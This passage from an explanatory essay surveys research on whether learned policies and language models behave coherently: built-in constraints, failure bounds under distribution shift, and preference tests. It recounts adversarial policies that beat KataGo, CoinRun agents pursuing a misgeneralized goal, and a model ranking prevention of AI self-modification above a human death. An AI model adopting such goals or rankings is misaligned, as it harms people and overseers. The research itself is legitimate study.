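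Wang and Isola (2022), in *On the Learning and Learnability of Quasimetrics*, tested whether ordinary networks learn the triangle inequality from examples. Their smallest test had three points, a, b and c. The networks trained on every distance except the one from a to c, which the triangle inequality restricted to between 28 and 31. Over 100 runs, ordinary networks fitted the training distances almost perfectly, but often predicted a missing distance far outside that range. Networks with the triangle inequality built in fitted the training distances equally well and consistently predicted a missing distance within the range.

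They also proved that a family of learning methods can fail badly, including nearest-neighbor prediction, least-squares regression and, in the theoretical limit of very wide layers, ordinary networks. These methods treat a pair of points as one long list of numbers, so they can't detect when the same point appears first in one pair and second in another.

The proof compares two training sets about six points, w, w′, x, y, y′ and z. In both sets the distance from x to z is 100, say, and the distance from w to z is 1. Each set adds two more distances of 1:

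- Set 1: from x to y, and from y to w′. Since x reaches y at a cost of 1, the distance from y to z must be at least 99.
- Set 2: from x to y′, and from y to w. Since y reaches z through w, the distance from y to z can be at most 2.

The two sets differ only in the labels of points in second place, where y is swapped with y′ and w with w′. A method that attaches no meaning to the labels therefore predicts the same distance from y to z in both sets. If it fits the training data exactly and predicts 14, it breaks the triangle inequality by a factor of 6.7 in Set 1 (100 against 1 + 14) and 7 in Set 2 (14 against 2). Any other prediction gives a factor of about 7 or more in at least one set, and raising the prediction above 100 makes both violations worse.

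Wang and Isola extended this to large collections of points, where the method fails about half the time or more unless the training set contains almost all the pairs or very few of them. When it fails, it predicts a negative distance, fits the data arbitrarily badly, or violates the triangle inequality arbitrarily badly. This is a worst-case result, and they note that analyzing typical data might show when ordinary networks do learn good approximations.

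The remedy is to turn each point x into a list of numbers f₁(x), f₂(x), … and apply a fixed formula to two lists. One suitable formula is

d(x, y) = max_i max(0, fᵢ(y) − fᵢ(x)).

Each number's rise from x to z is at most the sum of its rises from x to y and from y to z, so the triangle inequality holds for any lists. The formula can also represent any true distances. For a finite set of points, if the list for x contains minus the distance from x to each point, the formula returns every distance exactly.

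Imposing the triangle inequality on an ordinary network would mean checking triples of states, and 1,000 states have nearly a billion ordered triples. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) builds the inequality into the architecture because it is the constraint that requires the most computation to impose directly. Architectures with the inequality built in go back at least to *An Inductive Bias for Distances* (2020).

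*Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings* (Wang and Isola, 2022) compared several network designs on predicting how many links it takes to get from one page to another in a map of 685,230 web pages. The table gives two errors for pairs of pages held out from training. The squared error uses distances rescaled so that far-off pages count less. The other error is measured in links and covers only pairs where the second page can be reached from the first.

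| Network | Triangle inequality | Squared error (×10⁻³) | Average error in links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Not enforced | 3.086 | 2.115 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for violations | Encouraged | 2.813 | 2.211 |
| Their first design | Guaranteed | 2.921 | 1.659 |
| Their second design | Guaranteed | 1.078 | 1.303 |
| Best distance that is equal in both directions | Guaranteed | 17.595 | 7.540 |

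The first guaranteed design had slightly higher squared error than an ordinary network with a penalty. The second had well under half the error of either, so the details of the design mattered as much as the guarantee. Building in too much can increase error. Links run one way, and the network in the last row, which can't represent this, had almost six times the squared error of an ordinary one.

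A network built to satisfy a property of the optimal solution may be unable to represent the intermediate estimates that lead to it. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) points out that many algorithms find the lowest costs by first estimating the costs of imperfect policies, and these costs need not obey the triangle inequality. For example, a policy may take a long detour from A to C but go directly from A to B and from B to C. A network that enforces the inequality can't represent the cost of that detour and can give the algorithm wrong estimates, so the paper develops a training method better suited to quasimetrics.

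### Totals and forbidden combinations

A designer can also add a fixed last step that corrects an ordinary network's outputs to make them coherent. *End-to-End Learning of Coherent Probabilistic Forecasts for Hierarchical Time Series* (Rangapuram et al., 2021) does this for forecasts. A company's regional forecasts should add up to its national forecast, but separate predictions rarely do. The last step moves each set of predictions to the nearest set that adds up. This step is part of the network during training, so the weights adjust to it.

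Suppose a network forecasts sales of 60 in the north, 50 in the south and 100 in total. The regional forecasts add up to 110, which is 10 more than the forecast total. The smallest correction that makes the forecasts add up, measured by the sum of squared changes, subtracts 3.33 from each region and adds 3.33 to the total, which gives 56.67, 46.67 and 103.33.

This kind of coherence improves accuracy overall. The true figures also add up, so moving the forecasts to the nearest set that adds up can't take them further from the truth. If true sales are 55, 50 and 105, the sum of squared errors falls from 50 to 16.7. But the forecast for the south, which was exactly right, becomes 3.33 too low. The adjustment can also break constraints it doesn't cover. For example, forecasts of 1, 20 and 12 become −2, 17 and 15, which add up but include negative sales.

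Other output layers exclude forbidden combinations of answers. In the daffodil example, the model gave a probability of 0.9 that a daffodil is a flower and 0.4 that it is mortal. A final step can replace the second number with the larger of the two, so that the probability of being mortal is never lower than the probability of being a flower. This step doesn't identify which number was wrong, so if the network had misclassified a plastic daffodil as a real one, the step would spread the error to the second answer.

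*TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar restriction to whole texts. For example, a text might have to include the words "cat" and "politician" before it ends. The algorithm represents this rule as a set of states that record which words have appeared so far. For each state, it calculates the fewest tokens, or pieces of text, still needed to satisfy the rule. If "cat" takes one token, "politician" three and the marker that ends the text one, the minimum at the start is five. Before each new token, the algorithm blocks any choice that would leave too few tokens to satisfy the rule. With a limit of 20 tokens, if a text has used 15 without either word, the next token must begin one of them.

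Collura and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies the rule if any text within the limit can. The guarantee holds for any model that generates text token by token, without retraining. But the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the rule, and the algorithm tracks several candidate texts at once, so it uses more than one forward pass per token. It also isn't guaranteed to find the most probable text that satisfies the rule.

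### Whether built-in structure survives scale

When a formula relates different descriptions of the same thing, a designer can build a network that treats them consistently. For example, rotating a molecule changes the coordinates of its atoms but not its energy, and the forces on the atoms should rotate with it. A network f is *equivariant* if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every rotation g and input x, so rotating the input transforms the output to match. Equivariant designs guarantee this for any weights. An ordinary network can learn it approximately through *data augmentation*, which adds rotated copies of the training examples.

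This makes physics a good place to compare built-in structure with learned structure. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, trained two kinds of transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict how three to ten rigid objects move as they fall and collide. One was a standard transformer and the other was equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in position. Training compute ranged from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. For a compute budget C, the lowest errors were about

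1.03 / C^0.268 for the standard network, and
0.14 / C^0.236 for the equivariant one.

The equivariant network's error was lower by about a factor of 2 at every budget. By the first formula, the standard network would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its error. It is unclear whether the advantage shrinks as compute grows, because the uncertainty in the two exponents is larger than the difference between them. Taken literally, the formulas imply that it falls from a factor of 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, and would vanish near 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget tested.

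Training time may fall by much less than a factor of 13. Equivariant networks use many small operations that run slowly on current hardware, and Brehmer and colleagues found that two networks with the same nominal compute could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten.

They also varied the amount of data while holding compute at 10¹⁸ operations. With few distinct examples, the standard network fell much further behind the equivariant one, but augmentation closed this gap when training repeated the examples thousands of times. When there was enough data to use each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network kept its lead. Both networks had some structure built in. Neither depended on the order of the objects' parts, and both had to move each object as a rigid whole, a constraint that had substantially improved results in early trials.

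*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) found a larger benefit on 34 million molecules. The equivariant networks' errors fell faster as compute grew, so their lead widened. This was also true when compute was measured in processor hours, which accounts for their slower performance on hardware. Adding a loss for errors on rotated copies didn't give an ordinary network the same benefit. However, the ordinary network wasn't a transformer, the general design that has scaled best elsewhere, because transformers had trained unstably on this task.

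Pres and colleagues argue that building structure into networks has often brought small gains compared with scale, and that general architectures trained on more data have often made it obsolete. They prefer to train models to produce consistent outputs without changing the architecture. Some prominent systems support their argument. Brehmer and colleagues acknowledge that recent models that predict the shapes of proteins and other molecules relied on data augmentation instead of built-in equivariance. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) adds evidence from image models, finding that model size, the amount of data and the training method could affect learned equivariance more than architecture did.

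The same paper found that networks designed for equivariance can still violate it. The proof of equivariance assumes a continuous image, but the network works with pixels, and the operations between its layers create detail too fine for the pixel grid to represent, an effect called aliasing.

Atoms have exact coordinates, which avoids the pixel problem. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) tested many current models of the forces between atoms. Those with built-in rotational equivariance scored above 0.98 out of 1, mostly 1.000, while those that had to learn it scored close to 0. Among models without built-in mirror symmetry, some respected it to the limits of machine precision and others failed, and the amount of training data alone didn't predict which.

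Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, are more favorable to learned symmetry. They report that unconstrained models often perform competitively and learn approximate equivariance to high accuracy with simple data augmentation. The two papers' findings may conflict less than the scores suggest, because a test that compares errors with numerical precision can fail a model whose errors are too small to affect most predictions. Small errors matter more when something can accumulate or exploit them, as a trader does by taking an agent through a long loop of trades.

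Built-in structure can also reduce accuracy on familiar cases. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) trains a network to guide a sampler, a program that draws values from a complicated probability distribution. Making the network equivariant to changes of scale helped it on distributions unlike those in training but made it somewhat worse on the kind it had trained on. According to the paper, an unrestricted network learns which scales are typical, which helps only as long as the scale doesn't change.

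These comparisons involve transformations that a designer can write down exactly. For language, nobody has a formula that generates every description of a medical treatment and nothing else. A designer can convert inputs to a standard form before scoring them, but a trained model would usually have to do the conversion, and its errors would carry over into the scores.

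## Rare and new situations: what a low average loss leaves open

When a designer can't build a relation into the architecture, the policy has to learn it from examples. The usual evidence that it has learned the relation is a low average loss. But premise 4 is about rare situations and new combinations, which may contribute almost nothing to that average.

### How much failure an average allows

Give each situation a violation score from 0, if the required relation holds, to 1, if it fails completely. Let ε be the average score over the training distribution, and take any set of situations with total probability p. The set adds p times its own average to ε, and all other situations add at least 0, so

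average violation on the set ≤ ε/p.

With ε = 0.001, the average violation can be up to 1% in situations that make up 10% of training, and up to 10% in situations that make up 1%. In situations that make up 0.1% or less, the policy can fail every time. A million decisions may contain a thousand complete failures, all of which could involve the same drug or the same type of contract.

Deployment also changes how often situations arise. If no situation is more than w times as frequent in deployment as in training, each situation's contribution to the average violation grows by at most a factor of w, so the average in deployment is at most wε. *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios* (Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) gives this as the standard argument that low error on one distribution implies low error on another, and points out that w is often enormous or infinite. For example,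 if ten independent features of a situation each become twice as common, situations with all ten become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as frequent. With ε = 0.001, the bound is then above 1 and rules nothing out.

For situations absent from training, no finite w exists. A policy could fail in all of them without changing ε, so the damage is limited only by how often they occur. If they make up a share u of deployment, the average violation is at most wε + u, where w now covers only the situations seen in training. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) gives an example in which training covers n equally likely outcomes and testing adds one more. With n = 999 and ε = 0.001, the average violation in testing stays below 0.002, even if the policy always fails on the new outcome.

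### Combinations and structure

New combinations are much more common than new outcomes. Suppose an agent chooses between two bundles, each made of five goods from a catalog of 100. There are about 75 million bundles and 2.8 × 10¹⁵ pairs of bundles. A billion training comparisons cover fewer than one pair in two million, so almost every choice the agent faces will be new.

The agent may not need to have seen a pair of bundles to compare them correctly. If utility is additive, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its goods, 100 numbers are enough to decide every comparison. If goods also interact in pairs, as a printer and its ink do, there are 4,950 more numbers to learn, still far fewer than a billion comparisons. But if each bundle has an arbitrary value of its own, ranking them all takes at least 1.9 billion yes-or-no answers. So the number of unseen pairs of bundles matters less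 than whether the network learned the structure that connects them.

Even when w is infinite, a low training error can limit the deployment error if the correct and learned answers are both simple functions of the input. Suppose both are straight-line functions of x, training covers x from 0 to 1, and deployment covers 1 to 2. The two ranges share only an endpoint, yet the mean squared error in deployment can't be more than about 14 times the error in training, because two lines that nearly agree on one interval can't diverge much on the next. Kalavasis and colleagues prove a general version for polynomials of low degree.

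They also show that it can't hold for neural networks in general. They trained a polynomial and a six-layer network to reproduce a wave pattern inside a small rectangle. The polynomial continued the pattern over a significant area outside the rectangle, but the network failed completely there.

Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, show that when a whole is the sum of its parts, a learner may need to see a part only once. Suppose a bundle is worth 37 and contains four familiar goods worth 30 together. The fifth good must be worth 7, and the learner can use that value for any later bundle. The learner can't work out the separate values if a bundle contains two unfamiliar goods that appear nowhere else. Zhou and colleagues prove that if rare features are rare enough, most examples contain at most one of them, so a linear learner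 recovers nearly all the features it has seen.

They then tested whether neural networks do the same. Each input was three images with values from 0 to 9, and the network had to predict their sum. Most images were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from another dataset that each appeared once in training. Each test input contained two of these characters, which never appeared together in training. They also trained some networks with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorizing single examples.

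| How the network combines the three images | Training loss | Test loss | Test loss with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes each separately, then adds | 0.0004 | 0.176 | 2.874 |
| Processes each separately, then uses a linear layer | 0.0004 | 0.166 | 1.554 |
| Processes each separately, then uses a small network | 0.0010 | 0.135 | 0.645 |
| Mixes them from the first layer | 0.0023 | 22.967 | 23.651 |

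All four networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the one that mixed the images did over a hundred times worse on the new combinations. The designer had built some of the right structure into the others by keeping the images apart. These were small networks on a simple task, so the result shows only that you can't tell from a low training loss whether a network learned to combine parts.

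Additive structure doesn't help with a feature that never varied in training. In an example from Kalavasis and colleagues, the feature works like a switch, and the correct answer is 0 when it is off and 2 when it is on. If the switch is always off in training, a learner that always answers 0 makes no training errors, but it is wrong half the time once the switch is set at random.

### Estimating the unseen mass

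The bounds above use the average loss over the whole training distribution, but a designer sees only the loss on the examples drawn in training. The *unseen mass* is the total probability of the situations that training didn't draw. If we set aside one situation at random from a sample, the rest contain nothing of its kind exactly when its kind appears once in the sample. The share of these *singletons* in the sample therefore estimates the unseen mass, or the chance that the next situation will be of a new kind. This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If 50 of 1,000 customer requests are the only ones of their kind, we can expect about 5% of future requests to be of kinds missing from the sample.

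The share can be large when the distribution has a *long tail*, meaning many situations that are each rare but together common. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers 50,000 kinds of example, where the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. In a sample of 50,000, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. So a policy with no violations on its training sample could still fail in about 17% of new situations, even though the distribution hasn't changed.

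With 50,000 kinds, increasing the data from 50,000 examples to 500,000 would reduce the unseen mass to about 2.4%, because the larger sample would contain most of the kinds. With 50 million kinds, the same increase would reduce it only from about 50% to 38%.

Feldman used the example to explain why networks memorize odd cases. A kind that appears once may never come up again, or it may come up about once in every n situations. A learner can't tell which, so it does best to memorize every kind that appears once. With ten possible labels, the lowest achievable error in his example is about 15%, and failing to fit these kinds adds about 7 percentage points. Weight decay hurt Zhou and colleagues' networks in a similar way, because the networks lost the one example that contained each rare image.

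Feldman's model is pessimistic where kinds share structure, because it assumes that the learner often can't predict the label of an unseen kind. According to a 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

A designer can avoid these assumptions by testing the policy on fresh situations from the same distribution. If n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a policy that failed at that rate would pass all n tests only about 5% of the time. After a million tests without a failure, the bound is about three in a million. The policy could still fail every time on a set of situations that together make up a smaller share of the distribution than that.

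### Chance and selection

Such a set matters more when an opponent can steer the policy into it than when the policy meets it by chance. If situations arise by chance, a weakness with probability one in a million causes about one failure in a million decisions. An opponent who can steer the policy toward the weakness may cause a failure in every encounter, which raises the frequency of failure by a factor of w = 1,000,000.

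An agent's own optimization can have the same effect without an opponent. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 worthless plans and has a 0.1% chance of greatly overestimating each one, independently of the others. It picks the plan with the highest estimate, so it picks an overestimated plan whenever there is one. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In general, picking the highest-rated of k randomly drawn options can make any kind of option up to k times as common among the picks as among the options.

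Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, compared chance and selection in chess. Their networks learned to predict moves from written lists of moves alone, without a board. An illegal move showed that a network had lost track of the position the earlier moves produced.

The network played Black, and White always moved legally. In one condition, White played the legal move that the network considered most likely. In another, White moved at random. In a third, an adversary chose the White move that led the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. The table shows the share of games in which networks trained on random games made an illegal move.

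| Training games | White plays the network's preferred moves | White plays at random | White plays as an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 41.9% | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| 2 million | 40.8% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 17.2% | 67.3% | 97.2% |

With twenty times as much training data, the failure rate fell by more than half when White played the network's preferred moves and by almost a third when White played at random. Against the adversary, it fell by only about two percentage points. All 24 networks in the study, which varied in training data and objective, made some illegal moves.

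### Superhuman Go programs

These chess networks were small. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a much stronger player had the same kind of weakness. They used KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, which combines a network with tree search and learned by playing against itself. They trained an adversary in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights.

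The adversary was trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won over 97% of games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman, though it loses to amateurs. It wins by leading KataGo into positions that the program badly misjudges. The same strategy worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it themselves. KataGo still lost 72% of games when it searched ten million positions per move.

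*Agency and Coherence* suggests that with enough training, even the weak pressure from an environment with no other agents will accumulate. But KataGo still had the weakness after training for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor, always against an opponent of its own strength.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied how far retraining helps. KataGo's developer had added positions based on the original attack to the program's training, and the retrained program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues also alternated attack and defense for nine rounds, training each new version of the program against the latest adversary. As a third defense, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. Search is measured in visits,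 roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. By a separate estimate, KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 visits.

| Defense | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
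| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different adversaries, so they don't show how one adversary's success changes with search. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Its training used less than 5% as much compute as the defended program's, while the adversary that won 42% at 65,536 visits used 26% as much.

After nine rounds of retraining, the program lost only a few percent of games to the earlier adversaries, and attacks that worked at high levels of search became harder to find. But most of the new attacks were variants of the old one. Human players see little difference between these variants and find them about equally easy to defend against, while the program's defense against one variant didn't reliably work against the next.

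Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program only plays against opponents that reason as it does. They think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a robust program. But in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them.

### Coherent behavior toward the wrong end

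A policy can also fail in a new situation while its behavior remains coherent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for in training.

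A test of coherence would not detect the problem. In a simple grid world, Langosco and colleagues compared how probable a path was for an agent pursuing some goal and for a policy without one. The probability that a path was goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's old location, the same as for a path to its actual location. It was low, at 0.07, only for a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed. The misdirected path passes the test because it fits a utility function that rewards reaching the old location.

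The learned goal can also be a means to the rewarded one. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest took one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

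In CoinRun, parts of the same system learned different goals. The agent had an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated the value of each state and guided the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to states beside the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no clear difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. All 114 times the actor reached the wall, it ran through, leaving the states that the critic valued most. Moving right and reaching the wall had always coincided in training, so nothing had forced the actor and critic to learn the same goal.

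The CoinRun result complicates a reassuring argument in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. Millidge expects an amortized agent to behave in new situations much as it has before, whereas a direct optimizer with enough compute can depart from its past behavior without limit. But the CoinRun agent failed because it repeated its past behavior.

More varied training can prevent it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior when the coin could be anywhere. Such levels are 50 times as frequent in the test as in training, so by the earlier bound the average violation in the test can't exceed 50ε. Without them in training, there was no bound. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But in a maze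 where the reward was cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on its location.

The designer has to know which feature to vary. CoinRun's levels already differed in layout and obstacles, so the agent learned to run and jump, but it didn't learn to look for the coin. Making the agent more capable doesn't supply the missing information either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one model of how the world responds to its actions and another of what earns reward. If the reward model is systematically wrong, a better world model could make the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

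## Tests of coherence in language models

Developers train language models mainly to predict text and to give answers that people rate highly. If premises 3 and 4 are right, these models should be fairly coherent even though few developers train for coherence directly.

A language model may pick A over B, B over C, and C over A for several reasons. Random sampling may have produced the cycle, in which case it should disappear when each question is repeated many times. The wording or order of the options may have affected one of the choices. Or the model may have cyclic preferences that persist across repetitions and changes in wording or order. Most studies control for only some of these causes. The newest models named in these studies, such as GPT-5.4-mini, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, date from the first half of 2026, so the results may not hold for models released since July.

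### Fitting a utility function to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each prompt described two outcomes and asked which the model preferred. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

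They then fitted a utility to each outcome x, with an average μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models. Cycles also became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic, compared with 25% when choices are made by coin flip. But if 1% of all triples among 500 outcomes were cyclic, there would be about 207,000 cycles for a trader to find.

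Combining results from both orders of the options hides one kind of inconsistency. A model that always picks the first option chooses each outcome half the time, so the method records it as indifferent. In use, an agent usually gets each question in only one order, so such a model's choice would depend on which option came first.

The result gives some support to premise 4. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and few people can have written about, for example, whether a pet parrot is better than property rights for AIs. The training data probably covered most of the subjects but few of the comparisons, yet the models' choices came close to a single ranking. The held-out choices are weaker evidence, because Mazeika and colleagues held them out only when fitting the utilities and had no control over the language models' training data.

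*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and 88.9% in the worst case. But in behavioral experiments using these rankings, the study found a gap between the models' utilities and their behavior. Mazeika and colleagues had also found a looser connection when they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the highest-utility option only a little over 60% of the time.

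Numerical judgments are a stricter test of coherence than choices, because a model can rank options without cycles even if the sizes of its preferences don't add up. If a model values B at $10 more than A, and C at $5 more than B, it should value C at $15 more than A. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether one stable utility function, measured in dollars, could reproduce the averages of models' numerical judgments, and concluded that the judgments are not self-consistent.

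### Gambles and delays

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a gamble's utility equals the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They included gambles such as a 50% chance of $100 among the options and estimated their utilities in the same way. The mismatch shrank as models grew, even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the average utility of each possible Democratic candidate winning, weighted by their chances.

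Larger models were not more coherent when choosing between earlier and later rewards. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different amount after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a delay of n months divides an amount's value by 1 + kn for some constant k. Hyperbolic discounting fitted larger models' answers better, and exponential discounting, which keeps preferences consistent as time passes, fitted them worse.

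Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent abandon its plans. With k = 0.25 per month, $120 in a month is worth $96 now, so the agent takes $100 today. If both payments are delayed by a year, the $120 is worth $28.24 and the $100 is worth $25, so the agent prefers the $120. Once the year has passed, it switches to the $100. Exponential discounting avoids this because a further delay multiplies both values by the same factor. The experiment didn't test for such a reversal directly, since one of the payments was always immediate. A model would reverse its choice only if it applied the same curve again each time someone asked.

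### Asking during a different task

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities they measured were stable when they translated the prompts, reworded them, relabeled the options or added unrelated text. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, object that models are normally doing some task when they make a choice. They asked five models to compare 50 of these outcomes, both in a bare question and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason briefly before answering. In each context, every pair appeared ten times in each order.

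Overall rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes ranked significantly differently in at least two contexts. The changes were largest for animals, human lives and the AI's own survival. For example, when writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

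Trhlik and colleagues also calculated how many units of one outcome a model would trade for another. For the median pair, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest. The ratio was 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of this spread may be estimation error, especially for outcomes with utility close to zero, because a small error there changes the rate a lot. When they measured outcomes against large sums of money, the rate for a human life still varied by a factor of almost two.

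A companion experiment on opinions about countries helps rule out noise and wording as the cause. Changing the task significantly changed Llama-3.3-70B's choices in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrases and 5% for changes in sampling randomness.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context in both experiments, and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, was the least. This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence increases with size, because they measured coherence within one context. A model can have a nearly perfect ranking in every context and still be open to a money pump if a trader can move it from one task to another.

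Whether such a model is incoherent depends on what its utility function may take into account. A model might reasonably pick a more surprising option for a video script than for an essay. Trhlik and colleagues don't separate changes in the model's preferences from changes in its prediction of what the user expects. However, the value of preventing a death should not depend on whether the model is writing an essay or a news article.

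The length of an answer can have a similar effect. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) gave five small models 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps taking food. They estimated how much weight each model gave to 301 values, such as honesty and privacy, from the actions it chose in short answers. They then asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of importance and estimated the weights again from how early each value appeared.

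The two sets of weights were only weakly correlated. Rankings from 10 and 20 arguments also agreed more with each other than either did with rankings from 5. Training the models to follow instructions and human preferences improved consistency only modestly. But the low correlation between short and long answers is hard to interpret, because short answers measure which action a model chooses and long answers measure how it orders arguments. A person who values honesty most might still begin with a practical point. Comparing long answers with each other avoids this problem, but some of their disagreement is noise, since repeated answers to the same prompt also ranked the values differently.

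### Cycles in models used as judges

Developers often use language models to decide which of two answers is better. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three models in this role on questions that need long answers. They asked for each judgment three times and took the majority, which removes some of the sampling noise. The judgments formed cycles in 4.7% of the triples they could test for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash.

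These shares exclude triples that Jahan and colleagues treated as untestable. If B beats both A and C, no result between A and C can complete a cycle. With such triples excluded, a judge that picked winners at random would score at least 33%, compared with 25% if all triples were counted.

The order of the answers may have caused some of the cycles. When Jahan and colleagues swapped the two answers, agreement with human preferences fell by 2.0 percentage points for Gemini and 1.7 for Llama, and rose by 0.5 for GPT-4o. The judges with more cycles were therefore also more sensitive to order. The questions and answers came from public sources, including Reddit and Stack Exchange, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

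A much simpler judge avoids cyclic preferences with little loss of agreement with people. Jahan and colleagues scored each answer on nine qualities, such as coherence and completeness, and fitted a linear model to the differences between the scores. The model in effect gives each answer a single overall score, so its preferences cannot form a cycle. It matched human judgments 68.3% of the time, compared with 69.4% for GPT-4o.

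### One noisy ranking or several rankings

If noise causes the cycles, a single ranking could still describe a model's preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this on seven open models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders, with four versions of the prompt and random letters as labels.

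Chawla and colleagues tested whether a model's choices fit a single noisy ranking. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If every item has a fixed score and the same kind of independent random noise, the model must choose A over C at least 80% of the time, because the score gap between A and C is larger than the gap in either of the other pairs. If it chooses A over C only 60% of the time, the deficit is 0.2. The researchers averaged the deficits over all triples and compared the average with simulations from a single noisy ranking. To exclude framing effects, they repeated the comparison with the prompt and the order fixed.

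The deficits were significantly larger than in the simulations for every model and task reported. The table gives this excess with the prompt and order fixed. The number in parentheses is the effective number of rankings in a second analysis, which fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to the choices.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.092 (2.4) | 0.058 (3.5) | 0.063 (4.9) | 0.077 (1.0) |
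| Gemma 3 12B | 0.086 (1.9) | 0.028 (1.0) | 0.024 (1.0) | 0.041 (1.0) |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.078 (4.9) | 0.024 (1.6) | 0.017 (3.0) | 0.021 (4.1) |
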